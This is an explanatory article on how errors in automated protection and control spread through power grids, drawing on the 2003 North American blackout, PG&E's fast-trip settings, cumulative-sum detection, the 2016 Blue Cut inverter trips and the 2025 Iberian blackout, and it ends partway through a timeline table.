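# How errors spread through automated detection and response in energy, transport and industry

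## How automated detection and response works, and how its errors spread

In automated detection and response, a system measures something, decides whether the measurement is abnormal, and acts on that decision without waiting for a person. Such a system is called a detection and response loop. Power grids, pipelines, aircraft, factories and driverless cars all depend on these loops, mostly because the faults they handle do damage before a person could react. Engineers call the computers and devices that control physical processes operational technology, to distinguish them from office computing.

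These loops work well nearly all the time. But their errors differ from ordinary breakdowns because a loop that makes an error also acts on it, and that action affects other equipment, much of which runs its own loops.

### From the relay to the control room

The simplest example is a relay that measures the current in a power line. If a tree touches the line, current surges to ground and the measured value exceeds a limit. The relay then opens a circuit breaker, a large switch that disconnects the line from the rest of the grid. An automatic disconnection or shutdown like this is called a trip.

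Relays are part of protection, which works in milliseconds to keep equipment from damage. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), a relay can trip in less than a tenth of a second. Control works over seconds to hold a quantity near a target, as when a utility's computers raise and lower the output of power stations to follow demand. Optimisation takes minutes because it looks for a better or cheaper way to run the whole system within safe limits, which requires an estimate of the whole system's state. On a grid, this estimate comes from a state estimator, a program that reconciles measurements with a model of the network. The one covering Ohio in 2003 was scheduled to run every five minutes. Alarms alert a person with a sound or a colour, and they affect the system only if that person notices and acts.

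A detector can make two kinds of error. A false alarm is a detection when nothing is wrong, and it causes a false trip if the system responds by disconnecting or stopping something. A miss is a real fault that the detector reports too late or not at all. Designers guard against both with validation, which means any check before acting (such as waiting for a reading to persist, comparing sensors or asking a person) or before releasing a change to software or settings. Checks before acting usually delay the response, and a real fault continues to do damage in the meantime.

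Every loop also needs a fallback state, in which it stops, disconnects, or hands over to a person when it cannot decide safely. Disconnecting is a sensible fallback for one generator but a poor one if every generator in a region does it in the same second.

### Four ways an error spreads

If a temperature sensor sticks at a high value, the controller that relies on it can shut down a machine that was running normally. A correct reading can have the same effect if the controller misclassifies it.

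The shutdown then changes what other devices measure. When a power line trips, its load moves to other lines according to the laws of circuits. Dobson, Carreras and Newman (2004) point out in *A criticality approach to monitoring cascading failure risk and failure propagation* that the extra load can reach distant lines as well as nearby ones. A relay on a distant line then measures a high current. Its reading is accurate, and its response may be correct according to its settings, even if the original trip was a mistake. A cascade is a sequence in which each failure or automatic response helps cause the next.

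Errors can also appear in many places at once without spreading from one device to another. If ten thousand devices share a design, a setting or an update, they will all mishandle the same conditions, which is called common-cause failure. Backups are especially vulnerable because they are often copies of the main system, so the same condition can make both fail.

Errors can also spread through missing alarms. A detector that has stopped working produces no alarms, just like a working one that has detected nothing, so people carry on as normal. They may also discount evidence from elsewhere because their own screens show no problem.

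### The blackout of 14 August 2003

All four occurred on one afternoon in 2003, in a blackout that affected an area of about 50 million people in the United States and Ontario. The relays and alarm software involved followed fixed rules and did not use machine learning.

The detection failures began at FirstEnergy, a utility in northern Ohio. Shortly after 14:14, its alarm program stalled while processing an event, and new data piled up until the buffers overflowed. The rest of the control system kept collecting valid measurements. The system had no alarm for this kind of failure, so it did not alert the operators. At 14:41 the server running the program failed, and its software moved automatically to a backup server with the alarm program still stalled. The backup failed thirteen minutes later. Technicians restarted the first server at 15:08. Its diagnostics showed every process running,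 but the alarm program was still frozen, and the technicians did not check with the control room.

Meanwhile American Electric Power, the neighbouring utility, had detected a trip on a line that it shared with FirstEnergy, and telephoned about it at 14:32 and again at 15:19. FirstEnergy's operator answered that he had no alarms and so saw no problem, which led American Electric Power to dismiss its own correct relay data as a "fluke". The regional coordinator, the Midwest ISO, might have caught the problem, but its state estimator was effectively out of service from 12:15 to 16:04, for part of that time because its model still showed a tripped line as in service.

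Between 15:05 and 15:41, three of FirstEnergy's 345-kilovolt lines touched overgrown trees and tripped while carrying 44%, 88% and 93% of their emergency ratings. The relays tripped them correctly, because the short circuits were real. But each trip shifted power onto the remaining lines. When the second line tripped, the load on the third jumped from an estimated 82% of its normal rating to 120%. Smaller lines began to fail as well. At 16:05:57 another large line, Sammis-Star, tripped even though it had no short circuit.

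The relay on Sammis-Star was an impedance relay, which divides voltage by current. A short circuit lowers the voltage and raises the current, so a low ratio normally means a fault. Such a relay has several zones. The widest, zone 3, reaches well past the end of its own line as a backup, with a delay of one or two seconds so that relays closer to the fault can act first. On Sammis-Star, a heavy overload and a sagging voltage together produced the same low ratio as a distant short circuit, so the relay tripped the line. "The relay operated as it was designed to do," the Task Force wrote. In the terms above, this was a false trip, since the line was in trouble but did not have the kind of fault zone 3 is meant to detect. The delay did not prevent the trip because it screens out only brief disturbances, and the overload persisted.

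In the next five minutes, another thirteen important lines tripped on zone 3 relays, or on zone 2 relays with similarly long reach. The Task Force called these relays "the common mode of failure that accelerated the geographic spread". By 16:13 the grid had lost more than 508 generating units at 265 power plants, many of which had disconnected to avoid damage. The investigators thought that without the relay trips, the overloaded lines might have stayed up for as long as 20 to 30 minutes before sagging into something, which might have given people or automatic schemes time to act. They based this on one real case, a smaller line that carried 160% to 180% of its normal load for 20 minutes. They said that the relays greatly widened the blackout and sped it up, but did not say that the relays caused it.

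Automatic responses also helped to stop the blackout from spreading. Line trips cut some areas off from the unstable region, and automatic load shedding, which disconnects some customers to bring demand back into line with supply, helped to keep most of New England supplied. The investigators' modelling indicated that cutting 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before Sammis-Star tripped would have averted the wider blackout. FirstEnergy had no automatic scheme to do that. Its operators might not have ordered the cut by hand even if their alarms had been working, since the investigators also found them inadequately trained for emergencies.

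There was some disagreement about what counted as a cause. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), the final report of the industry body that wrote the reliability standards, attributes the blackout to the decisions and omissions of people and organisations, and rejects explanations such as "the alarm processor failed". This is a fair reading of the record, since FirstEnergy's alarm software had failed before and the company had no procedure for making sure that operators knew whether their tools were working. However, the organisational account leaves out how the stalled alarm program and the relay settings kept the trouble hidden for over an hour and then let it cross several states in minutes.

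### How far a cascade goes

One number does much of the work in describing a cascade: the average number of further failures that each failure causes. Call it r (the research papers write λ). One failure leads on average to r more, those lead to r² more, and so on. The expected total, with the first failure included, is

1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1/(1 − r), provided that r is below one.

When r is 0.5, the total is 2. It rises to 10 when r is 0.9 and 20 when r is 0.95, so when r is close to 1, a small increase can make cascades much worse with little warning. When r is 1 or more, the total has no limit and the cascade may not stop by itself, although chance still ends many cascades early. Dobson, Kim and Wierzbicki (2010), in *Testing branching process estimators of cascading failure with data from a simulation*, calculated the odds for a system of 1,000 components and a small initial disturbance.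 The chance of losing all 1,000 was 2.5% when r was 1 and about 80% when r was 2.

Heavier loading raises r, because a busy line has more power to shed onto its neighbours when it trips, and the neighbours have less room to take it. Dobson and colleagues show that if something blocks some of the potential failures, so that only a fraction p go ahead, the ratio becomes p × r. A check that stopped half of the further trips in a cascade with r at 0.9 would therefore lower r to 0.45 and the expected total from 10 to just under 2.

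Measured values of r are mostly low. In *Exploring cascading outages and weather via processing historic data*, Dobson, Carrington and colleagues (2017) grouped 10,942 automatic line outages, recorded over 14 years by a large North American utility, by time. Outages less than an hour apart counted as one cascade, and outages within a minute of each other counted as one generation within a cascade. Of the resulting 6,687 cascades, 84% ended in the first generation. The average r was 0.28, which gives about 1.4 outages in total for each initial outage, including the initial one. The average was 0.55 in cascades involving bad weather and 0.13 in the rest.

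The weather figure needs careful interpretation. The researchers warn that sorting failures by time cannot distinguish a line that fails because its neighbour failed from one that fails because the same storm reached it. Common-cause failure raises a related problem, because twenty devices that trip together on a shared setting count as twenty initial failures, and r may stay low even when the damage is large. The same records show something similar, with two lines failing together at the start of 8.4% of cascades, when independent failures would have produced at most 0.2%. One likely cause is substation wiring, where certain faults disconnect two lines at once.

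Ren and Dobson (2008), in *Using Transmission Line Outage Data to Estimate Cascading Failure Propagation*, caution that r averages over quiet and stressed periods, and over strong and weak parts of a network, so a long-run figure of 0.28 is a poor guide to how failures were spreading in Ohio at 16:06 on that August afternoon. They describe the model as generating numbers of failures that match the statistics of real cascades, not as showing that one failure causes the next.

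The ratio r also changes during a cascade. Dobson (2018), in *Finding a Zipf distribution and cascading propagation metric*, found from the fourteen years of records that the chance of a further generation rises as a cascade goes on. According to *Obtaining statistics of cascading line outages spreading in an electric transmission network* (2015), the next outage came on a non-neighbouring line in more than half of cases, on the same line in roughly a quarter, and on a neighbouring line in only about a sixth, so the picture of falling dominoes is misleading. Load shedding and the breakup of the grid into separate islands also limit real cascades, but the simple sum leaves them out. Some newer models drop the single ratio. In *Cascading Contingency Analysis of Modern Power Systems Using a Stochastic Hybrid Systems Framework* (2026), the chance of each further line outage depends on how heavily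 that line is loaded at the time.

### Where machine learning sits

Machine learning has entered these systems unevenly. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) sorts examples of its use by the levels of the Purdue Model, a standard way of dividing an industrial site, from the sensors at the bottom to the business offices at the top. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote the guidance with eight other security agencies, and the nine represent seven countries. The examples include potential uses as well as established ones, so the table does not show what plants run today.

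| Level | What is there | Examples of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, valves, motors and other field devices | Data for training predictive models or identifying deviations |
| 1 | Local controllers | Small pre-trained models for detecting anomalies, balancing load or maintaining a known safe state |
| 2 | Supervision of one process or production line | Models that look for early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators |
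| 3 | Supervision of a whole site | Predictions of maintenance needs; recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Language models and AI agents for workflow; analysis of plant and office data for threats |

At level 1, a learned model can be part of a loop that acts on its own, much as a relay does. At levels 2 and 3, the models in the examples mostly advise a person, so their errors would spread through alarms and recommendations. Language models are typically used at levels 4 and 5, often on data exported from the plant, although the guidance also mentions autonomous defence of both office and plant systems at those levels.

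Several of the hazards that CISA and its partners list resemble what happened in Ohio. False or faulty alarms can stop healthy equipment and distract operators, and operators who rely on an AI system can miss whatever it fails to detect. Another hazard is drift, in which a model loses accuracy as the plant changes and the incoming data stop resembling its training data. A relay's setting can also become outdated, but an engineer can look it up. The reasons for a model's decision may be much harder to recover, which makes the error harder to diagnose and correct.

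## Speed against false alarms: California's fast-trip power lines

Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) delivers power to much of northern and central California, where an arc from a damaged line can start a wildfire. Since 2021, whenever fire danger is high, the company has removed most of the delay before its protective devices shut off a line. It calls the programme Enhanced Powerline Safety Settings, and such settings are commonly known as "fast trip". According to the California Public Utilities Commission's web page *Protective Equipment and Device Settings (PEDS)*, devices on these settings shut off power within a tenth of a second when something touches a line. They compare measurements with fixed thresholds and use no machine learning. PG&E has to report both the fires and the outages, so the benefits and harms of a faster response are fairly clear.

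### Why protective devices normally wait

A rural power line has a main line with side branches. A circuit breaker at the substation feeds the main line. Partway along is a recloser, a switch on a pole that opens on a fault and can close again by itself, and fuses protect the side branches. If a tree falls on a side branch beyond the recloser, the same fault current flows through the breaker, the recloser and the branch's fuse at the same moment, and its size does not reliably show which device is nearest to the tree.

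Engineers solve this by staggering the devices' response times. They choose a fuse that melts quickly, set the recloser to wait a few tenths of a second longer, and set the breaker to wait longer still. If the fuse clears the fault, the current falls to normal, the other two devices reset without opening, and only the homes on that branch lose power. If the fuse fails, the recloser opens as a backup. The wait is a form of validation, because a device opens only if the surge lasts longer than the next device down the line needs to clear it.

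The fault keeps arcing during the wait, and in dry grass a few tenths of a second may be enough to start a fire. Setting every device to trip fast shortens the arc but upsets the order in which the devices act. The recloser can open before the fuse melts, so a thousand homes may lose power because of a fault on a branch that serves thirty. If several devices open for one fault, the repair crew has more line to search. The CPUC notes that breaker settings preserve some of this coordination.

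Fast devices also trip on brief faults that slower ones would ignore. *ISM Status Update Report 6* (PG&E Independent Safety Monitor, 2025) mentions arcing in underground cable connectors, which lasts less than one cycle of the current (a sixtieth of a second) but causes outages when the fast settings are on. Under ordinary settings, a recloser can switch the line back on after a few seconds, so a branch that has already fallen clear causes only a flicker. After a fast trip, PG&E normally sends a crew to patrol the line before restoring power, and the outage can last for hours.

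### Fires, outages and customers

San Diego Gas & Electric has used sensitive settings in extreme fire weather since about 2010, and Southern California Edison began a similar programme in 2018. PG&E followed in 2021 with a pilot on 11,500 miles of line and has since extended the settings to about 46,000 miles, which serve some 2 million customers. Its staff assess the fire risk every day and decide which circuits need the settings.

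The outage figures for 2021 in the table below come from RCRC, an association of rural California counties. Most of the other figures come from Filsinger Energy Partners, the consultancy that acts as PG&E's independent safety monitor, in its 2025 report and its *PG&E Independent Safety Monitor Status Update Report* (2026). A reportable ignition is, broadly, a fire that involves the utility's equipment and spreads more than a metre.

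| Year | Fast-trip outages | Customer interruptions | Average minutes without power | Reportable ignitions with settings on | Estimated fall in ignition rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | about 600 | about 650,000 | – | – | 74.1% |
| 2022 | 2,379 | 2,083,985 | 176 | 31 | 68.8% |
| 2023 | 2,263 | 1,972,285 | 193 | 22 | 72.7% |
| 2024 | 2,820 | 2,306,579 | 150 | 47 | 65% (high-risk days) |
| 2025 | 1,186 (January to July) | – | 137 | below 22 | 69% (high-risk days) |

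A household that lost power three times counts as three interruptions. The 2024 interruptions affected 917,227 different customers, about half of those whose lines had the fast-trip settings. About 107,000 customers had five or more outages that year, and about 20,000 had five or more in each of three consecutive years.

The average outage became shorter, but until 2025 the last customers to be reconnected waited longer. The average time to restore everyone rose from 351 minutes in 2022 to 410 in 2024, then fell in 2025 to its lowest level of the four years. The two measures probably diverged because PG&E had divided its lines into shorter sections, which let crews reconnect most people while still searching the section with the fault. PG&E explains in its August filing to the regulator, *EPSS Monthly Outages Report* (2026), that its 60-minute target was for responding to an outage, not for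 ending it. In 2024 crews responded within an hour 93% of the time, but fully restored power within an hour in only 14% of cases.

According to the same filing, which covers outages from January to July 2026, PG&E knows that a customer depends on an electric pump for well water only if the customer documented it when applying for a generator rebate. The monitor's figure of 6,475 affected well-water customers in 2024 is therefore almost certainly too low.

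### How many fires did the settings prevent?

To estimate how many fires would have started under the old settings, PG&E picked out the lines and days from 2018 to 2020, before the programme began, when conditions would have met the criteria for the fast settings. It then compared ignitions per mile of line per day on those lines and days with the rate on lines that had the fast settings on. The table shows the resulting reductions for 2021 to 2023.

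Applying those percentages to the ignition counts suggests that the settings prevented about 68 fires in 2022 and 59 in 2023, or one for every 35 to 39 outages. In one respect, this ratio overstates the disruption per fire prevented, because many of the faults would have tripped a slower device too. The settings add disruption through needless trips and through trips on real faults that cut off more people for longer.

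PG&E changed the method in 2024 and now compares ignition rates within each level of its fire danger index (R1 to R5), concentrating on days rated R3 or higher. In its historical data, fires on those days account for 95% of the area burned and all the deaths and destroyed buildings. The reduction in the ignition rate on those days was 65% in 2024. PG&E's *Annual Implementation Report for 2025 Wildfire Mitigation Plan* (2026) gives 69% through 2025, for the fast settings together with a newer system that detects fallen wires. Filsinger Energy Partners' report gives 65% in its summary and 69% in its body.

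Other published figures are higher. PG&E announced an 80% reduction for 2021, measured against the average of the previous three years, and, in material carried by Crossings TV, a reduction of more than 72% for 2024 on primary distribution lines. These figures can't be compared as a trend because they cover different lines and conditions.

All of these are before-and-after comparisons, and PG&E was also trimming trees, burying lines and shutting off power ahead of dangerous winds. The company attributes the recent decline in ignitions mainly to the combination of fast settings and planned shutoffs. Weather also matters a great deal. Reportable ignitions in the high-threat districts rose from 65 in 2023 to 102 in 2024, then fell to 57 in 2025. The monitor did not independently confirm most of the data that PG&E supplied. Still, a fall of about two thirds that persists after adjusting for weather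 is hard to explain unless the settings had a real effect, even if their exact share is uncertain.

### Complaints and the regulator

In October 2021 the CPUC's president, Marybel Batjer, wrote to PG&E's chief executive and required the company to report on every fast-trip outage. The next month, after rain had lowered the fire risk, PG&E returned circuits to their earlier settings. It told customers that the fast-trip settings had made the system safer but had caused "more frequent, longer-duration outages", according to YubaNet's *PG&E reverts settings on fast trip feature* (2021).

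One complaint was that fast-trip outages come without warning, unlike planned shutoffs, which PG&E can announce in advance. *Enhanced Powerline Safety Settings* (2022), a fact sheet from the regulator, the CPUC, acknowledged the reported drop in ignitions but described frequent outages that came without notice and could last hours or days. By then several parties had filed a motion asking the CPUC to regulate the programme, and in March 2023 the CPUC held a public workshop on fast-trip outages.

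RCRC accepted that the settings prevented fires but argued that PG&E should also strengthen its lines so that fewer faults would occur. The spending record gives this argument some support. The PG&E Independent Safety Monitor's *ISM Status Update Report 7* (2025) describes how PG&E moved investment from reliability to wildfire prevention after 2017. The average customer's time without power, excluding major storms, rose from 96 minutes in 2015 to 276 in 2024. The monitor attributes the rise to the reduced investment, the planned shutoffs and the fast settings, but does not say how much each contributed. Milder weather and new reliability work helped lower the figure to 224 minutes in 2025, but PG&E remained in the worst quarter of American utilities.

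### Refining the settings

Much of the later work limited the disruption from each trip. Between 2023 and 2025 PG&E added 507 devices that divide lines into shorter sections, and the average number of customers per outage fell by about 15%. Before 2025, the company kept the settings on for the whole peak season after the first dangerous day on about a third of the affected circuits, all of them inland. It now turns them on and off as the risk changes. In a 2025 trial, crews could re-energise a line without patrolling it first if they learned that the danger had passed since the daily assessment. They did this in eleven outages, of which nine lasted 21 minutes on average and the other two lasted less than five minutes.

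PG&E says it has also refined the settings to reduce false tripping, but nobody knows exactly how many false trips there are. Crews found no cause for 45.6% of fast-trip outages in 2022 and 31.9% in 2025. Some of these were probably real contacts, since a bird or a branch may be gone before anyone arrives. Part of the drop came from better bookkeeping, as PG&E began to match outages with records of lightning strikes.

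The settings also miss faults. PG&E's investigators found that 71 of 171 ignitions in high-risk areas in 2023 and 2024 were on circuits with the fast settings enabled. Of these, 39 involved high-impedance faults, in which a broken wire or a tree offers so much resistance that little current flows. More than half of those faults did not trip the protective devices. Faster tripping does not help if the current stays below the level that triggers the device, so PG&E is lowering that threshold for current leaking to ground.

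PG&E has also installed downed conductor detection on about 2,000 devices. This software looks for the irregular current produced when a fallen wire arcs against the ground. In 2024 it caused 360 outages, of which PG&E judged that 55, or 15%, had probably prevented a fire. The company listed 44% of the outages as caused by its own operations, and told the PG&E Independent Safety Monitor that these were mostly "nuisance trips" from faults in the devices' algorithms. After software updates, the system caused 217 outages in 2025, of which 45, or 21%, had probably prevented a fire.

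A correct trip can still end in a fire if people misjudge the cause. In one case, fog hid bark on a line, the patrol found nothing, and the crew switched the power back on with the fault still there. Ignitions of this kind rose from two in 2021 to seven in 2024, with nine more by the middle of 2025. This mistake is easier to make when a trip is unexplained, because a patrol that finds nothing may be looking at a healthy line or may have missed the fault.

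### Adding up weak evidence

A direct short circuit can raise the current so far above normal that a few milliseconds of data are enough to detect it. The current leaking from a wire lying on dry ground is much harder to distinguish from normal variation, so a detector has to combine many measurements. PG&E and its suppliers are developing an algorithm that would add up the small leakage from such a high-impedance fault over time.

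The classic method is the cumulative-sum detector, which the British statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954. For each new measurement x, it calculates how much more likely that value would be after a fault than before one, and takes the logarithm. It adds the result to a running total S:

new S = the larger of 0 and [old S + ln(probability of x after the fault ÷ probability of x in normal operation)].

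Each measurement raises the total, S, if it looks like a fault and lowers it if it looks normal. The alarm goes off when S reaches a threshold h. S resets to zero whenever it would fall below zero, because otherwise a long quiet period would build up a large negative total that a real fault would have to cancel before the alarm could sound.

Suppose normal readings follow a bell curve and a fault raises their average by one standard deviation. A reading x standard deviations above the normal average adds x − 0.5 to the total, S. Starting from 0, readings of 0.2, 1.4, 0.9 and 2.1 would bring S to 0, 0.9, 1.3 and 2.9. The average contribution is −0.5 in normal operation, so S keeps falling back to zero, but it rises to +0.5 after the fault, so S climbs.

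Two approximations describe the trade-off:

average time between false alarms ≈ e^h samples

average delay in detecting a fault ≈ h ÷ (average evidence per sample after the fault).

For one false alarm per thousand samples, h must be about 6.9, the natural logarithm of 1,000. The delay is then 6.9 ÷ 0.5, or about 14 samples. For one per million, h is about 13.8 and the delay about 28 samples, so doubling the delay makes false alarms a thousand times rarer. e^h is only a lower limit on the time between false alarms. The real time in this example is several times longer, but it grows with h in the same way. In 1971 the mathematician Gary Lorden proved that, when false alarms are rare, no other method can do substantially better on worst-case average delay.

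The size of the shift affects the delay even more than the threshold does. Under the same assumptions, the evidence per sample is half the square of the shift, measured in standard deviations. A shift of three standard deviations provides 4.5 units per sample, so the detector needs only one or two samples to reach the threshold of 6.9. A shift of half a standard deviation provides 0.125 units per sample, so the detector needs about 55. High-impedance faults are troublesome because they produce small shifts, and a detector tuned to find them quickly will also respond to a good deal of ordinary noise.

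The formulas assume that each sample provides independent evidence. A sensor stuck one standard deviation too high adds 0.5 to the total every time, just as a real fault would, and sets off the alarm after about 14 samples. Waiting longer delays that false alarm but does not prevent it, as with the Sammis-Star relay in 2003. Faster sampling also helps only up to a point, because readings taken very close together often share the same noise.

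### Why most alarms can be false

When real faults are rare, even a detector with low error rates can be wrong nearly every time it raises an alarm. For example, a detector might check a line in short windows of time, with a real fault in one window in 100,000. It detects 99% of the faults and gives a false alarm in 0.1% of the normal windows.

Ten million windows contain 100 faults, of which the detector reports 99. The other 9,999,900 windows produce about 10,000 false alarms. The share of alarms that are correct is

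99 ÷ (99 + 10,000) ≈ 1%.

With one-second windows, this amounts to about 86 false alarms a day and one real fault about every 28 hours. Catching the last 1% of faults would hardly change the ratio. To make half of the alarms correct, the designer would have to cut the false alarm rate a hundredfold, to about one in 100,000. With the cumulative-sum detector and a shift of one standard deviation, that adds about nine samples to the delay.

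A second detector can also reduce false alarms, without a longer wait. If two detectors with these error rates err independently, and the system acts only when both report a fault, about 91% of its alarms are correct and it still catches 98% of the faults. But a common-cause failure, such as a faulty shared input, would remove most of this benefit.

Acting on alarms can be worthwhile even when most of them are false. If missing a fault does 1,000 times as much harm as a false trip, it is worth tripping whenever the chance of a real fault exceeds about one in 1,000, a threshold that even the detector above meets. This is roughly PG&E's reasoning about fast trips. An hour without power does little harm compared with a town on fire, and the company switches the settings on only in dangerous weather, when a missed fault would do the most harm. The reasoning is harder to accept for the 20,000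 customers who keep losing power, and it leaves out the danger of outages to people who rely on medical equipment.

### When waiting is cheap and when it is fatal

Waiting does little harm if evidence builds up faster than damage does. An overheating transformer may take many minutes to reach a dangerous temperature, so its controller has time to average hundreds of readings before acting. A delay may also protect the wider system. Engineers added one to the solar inverters so that a momentary false reading would not disconnect them. But Uber's engineers built a one-second delay into a self-driving test car to suppress false braking, and a car can hit a pedestrian within that second.

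When a power line arcs, waiting does harm almost immediately. PG&E is testing still faster settings in 2026 on ten circuits with 930 miles of line, for use only when its fire danger index reaches R4 or higher. According to Filsinger Energy Partners, these settings cut the time to clear a fault from nine cycles of the current (0.15 seconds) to four (about 0.07 seconds), and the energy of the fault by up to 55%. The energy reduction is consistent with the shorter time, since an arc of constant power that lasts four ninths as long releases about 56% less energy. PG&E expects the faster settings to cause larger outages, and is adding sensors and on-call staff to shorten them.

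The field evidence for the extra speed is thin. PG&E reports about 4.5 times as many ignitions in such weather when the device's delay was above 60 milliseconds, but this figure is based on 20 ignitions over four years, 11 with longer delays and 9 with shorter ones. The comparison also depends on how many devices had each setting. The laboratory tests, in which shorter arcs were less likely to start a fire, are stronger evidence.

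The effect of a false trip also depends on where it happens. Most of PG&E's fast settings are on distribution lines, which carry power to customers, so a needless trip mainly affects the people beyond the switch. On a transmission network with many paths, the lost line's load would move onto neighbouring lines, as it did in Ohio. PG&E has extended the fast settings to some transmission lines, mostly ones that feed an area from a single direction. For lines in the interconnected network, it is installing protection that lets the relays at the two ends of a line communicate, so they can confirm that a fault lies between them and trip at once, without waiting for another device to clear it.

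## Generators that disconnected themselves: the Iberian blackout of 2025

Generators have protection that disconnects them when extreme voltage or frequency could damage them. But a grid needs its generators most when conditions are abnormal, so regulators require them to stay connected during short disturbances, which is called ride-through. The rules set how far voltage or frequency must stray, and for how long, before a generator may disconnect. On 28 April 2025, solar, wind and other plants in Spain disconnected one after another as the voltage rose, and mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power within about 90 seconds. The plants' protection compared measurements with fixed thresholds and did not use machine learning.

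The voltage in Spain really was high, but in a smaller case in California in 2016, most of the generation that was lost disconnected because of an incorrect reading.

### The Blue Cut fire: a false frequency reading

Solar panels produce direct current, which an inverter converts into the alternating current used by the grid. The inverter continually measures the grid's voltage wave to stay synchronized with it. This wave repeats 60 times a second (60 hertz, or Hz) in North America and 50 times in Europe. Frequency falls when demand exceeds generation, so a very low reading normally means the grid is in serious trouble.

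At 11:45 on 16 August 2016, the Blue Cut fire in southern California caused a short circuit on a 500-kilovolt (kV) line. The line's protection cleared the fault in about 42 milliseconds. Solar output fell by nearly 1,200 megawatts (MW), although the fault had not cut off any solar plant. NERC's *1,200 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2017) attributes about 700 MW of the loss to inverters that measured a frequency below 57 Hz. The true frequency of the western grid never fell below 59.867 Hz.

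The error came from measuring too quickly. A short circuit can shift the voltage wave suddenly in time, and an inverter that calculates frequency from a very short stretch of the wave will treat the shift as a change of frequency. At 60 Hz one cycle lasts 16.67 milliseconds. If a shift stretches a single cycle by 0.88 milliseconds, a measurement of that cycle alone gives

1 ÷ (0.01667 + 0.00088) ≈ 57 Hz.

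Real inverters use a more complex calculation but have a similar weakness. When manufacturers replayed recordings of the fault into their inverters, one model produced a reading close to 57 Hz. It was set to trip after 10 milliseconds at that level.

That setting came from a misunderstanding of the ride-through standard. In the western grid, the standard required generators to stay connected for three minutes at 59.4 Hz, for 30 seconds at 58.4 Hz, and for shorter times at lower frequencies. At 57 Hz or below, the standard's table listed "instantaneous trip". According to NERC, this meant that a generator may disconnect if it needs to protect itself, but the manufacturer and the plant developer had thought it required the generator to disconnect.

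The manufacturer and the California grid operator agreed on a delay of five seconds for low frequency and two seconds for high frequency. The distortion from a fault lasts a fraction of a second, so a reading that persists for five seconds is much more likely to be real.

The delay did not address the rest of the loss. About 450 MW came from inverters that correctly measured a low voltage and stopped supplying current, as their settings required, but stayed connected. They took about two minutes to return to full output. Another 100 MW or so tripped on excess current for reasons the manufacturers had not yet found.

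The local utility and the grid operator found ten more such losses by May 2017, three of them later on the day of the fire. NERC traced part of the problem to a standard for generators below 10 MW on local networks. The standard favoured quick disconnection so that a small generator would not keep an isolated section of line live. Manufacturers had used its requirements as default settings for much larger plants on the transmission grid, partly because those plants needed a safety certificate based on the standard. This created a common-cause failure, in which one fault could disconnect plants over a wide area.

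NERC issued an alert to the industry after its report, according to ESIG's *The Bluecut Fire and the Inadvertent Loss of 1200 MW*. Solar plants still lost output during ordinary faults after that. NERC's *2023 Southwest UT Disturbance Report* describes a widespread loss in Utah in April 2023.

### How a grid controls voltage

Voltage varies from place to place on a connected grid, while frequency is almost the same everywhere. Operators control voltage mainly through reactive power, the part of the power in an alternating-current grid that flows back and forth between the grid and its equipment without doing useful work. Engineers measure it in megavars (Mvar). Equipment can raise the voltage nearby by producing reactive power or lower it by absorbing reactive power.

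Bialek, a power engineer at Imperial College London, explains in the lecture *Iberian blackout* that a transmission line both produces and absorbs reactive power. It produces reactive power roughly in proportion to the square of its voltage, which hardly changes, and absorbs it in proportion to the square of its current, which changes a great deal. If the current halves, the line absorbs only a quarter as much. A lightly loaded line therefore produces more reactive power than it absorbs, which pushes the voltage up.

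Conventional power stations are the main means of controlling voltage. They can adjust their reactive power smoothly and automatically as the voltage changes. Operators can also connect shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power in fixed steps. Inverters can control voltage too, and Portugal required its wind and solar plants to do so.

Spain did not, and its rules instead required most wind and solar plants to operate at a fixed power factor, so they absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. For example, if a plant that produces 100 MW and absorbs 20 Mvar cuts its output to 60 MW, it absorbs only 12 Mvar. The other 8 Mvar stay on the grid and raise the voltage. The plant may do this when the voltage is already too high.

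### Before the collapse

ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, carried out the main investigation through an expert panel of 49 members from grid operators and regulators. Two experts from unaffected operators in Austria and Hungary led the panel, which published its final report on 20 March 2026.

On the mild, sunny morning of the blackout, wind and solar supplied about 70% of Spain's generation, much of it in the southwest, and Spain was exporting about 5,000 MW. Only ten conventional plants were providing automatic voltage control, and few were in the south. Ten was the lowest number on any day of 2025, according to the *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) by EPRI, an American research institute. One scheduled plant had become unavailable the night before, and nobody replaced it.

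Half an hour before the blackout, from 12:03 to 12:08, power and voltage oscillated 0.63 times a second, mostly within Spain and Portugal. The panel traced this to unstable inverter controls in one area of southern Spain, and Bialek identifies the source as a single solar plant. A slower oscillation, at about 0.2 times a second, followed from 12:19 to 12:22. It was a familiar pattern in which distant parts of the European grid swing against one another.

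The Spanish and French operators followed a protocol for such swings. They reconnected transmission lines inside Spain (ten, by Bialek's count) and cut exports to France. The swings died down, but both measures left less current on each line, so the lines absorbed less reactive power and the voltage rose. The operators had also disconnected some shunt reactors, because the voltage was low during parts of the swings, and had not reconnected them.

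Investigators disagree about how well this response worked. ENTSO-E's presentation *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) describes the measures as successful against the oscillations and notes that the voltage stayed within the operating range. EPRI argues that the repeated oscillations show that the operators had treated only the symptoms. In its view, starting conventional plants with equipment tuned to damp such swings tends to work better than reconnecting lines. The available gas plants would have taken too long to start, but EPRI notes that the public reports do not explain why the operators did not use hydroelectric plants.

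### Ninety seconds

By 12:32 the oscillations had subsided and the voltage on Spain's main 400 kV network had settled below 420 kV. The table lists what happened next, based on the panel's presentation and two summaries of its report, Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* and an article in the trade publication Digital Substation.

| Time | Event | Generation lost |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:57 | Large wind and solar plants reduce output; smaller ones reduce output or disconnect | about 700 MW |
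| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, cutting off wind and solar plants | 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants at two substations near Badajoz trip | 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants trip in Segovia, Huelva, Badajoz, Seville and Cáceres | 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe; automatic load shedding starts | |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France trip | |
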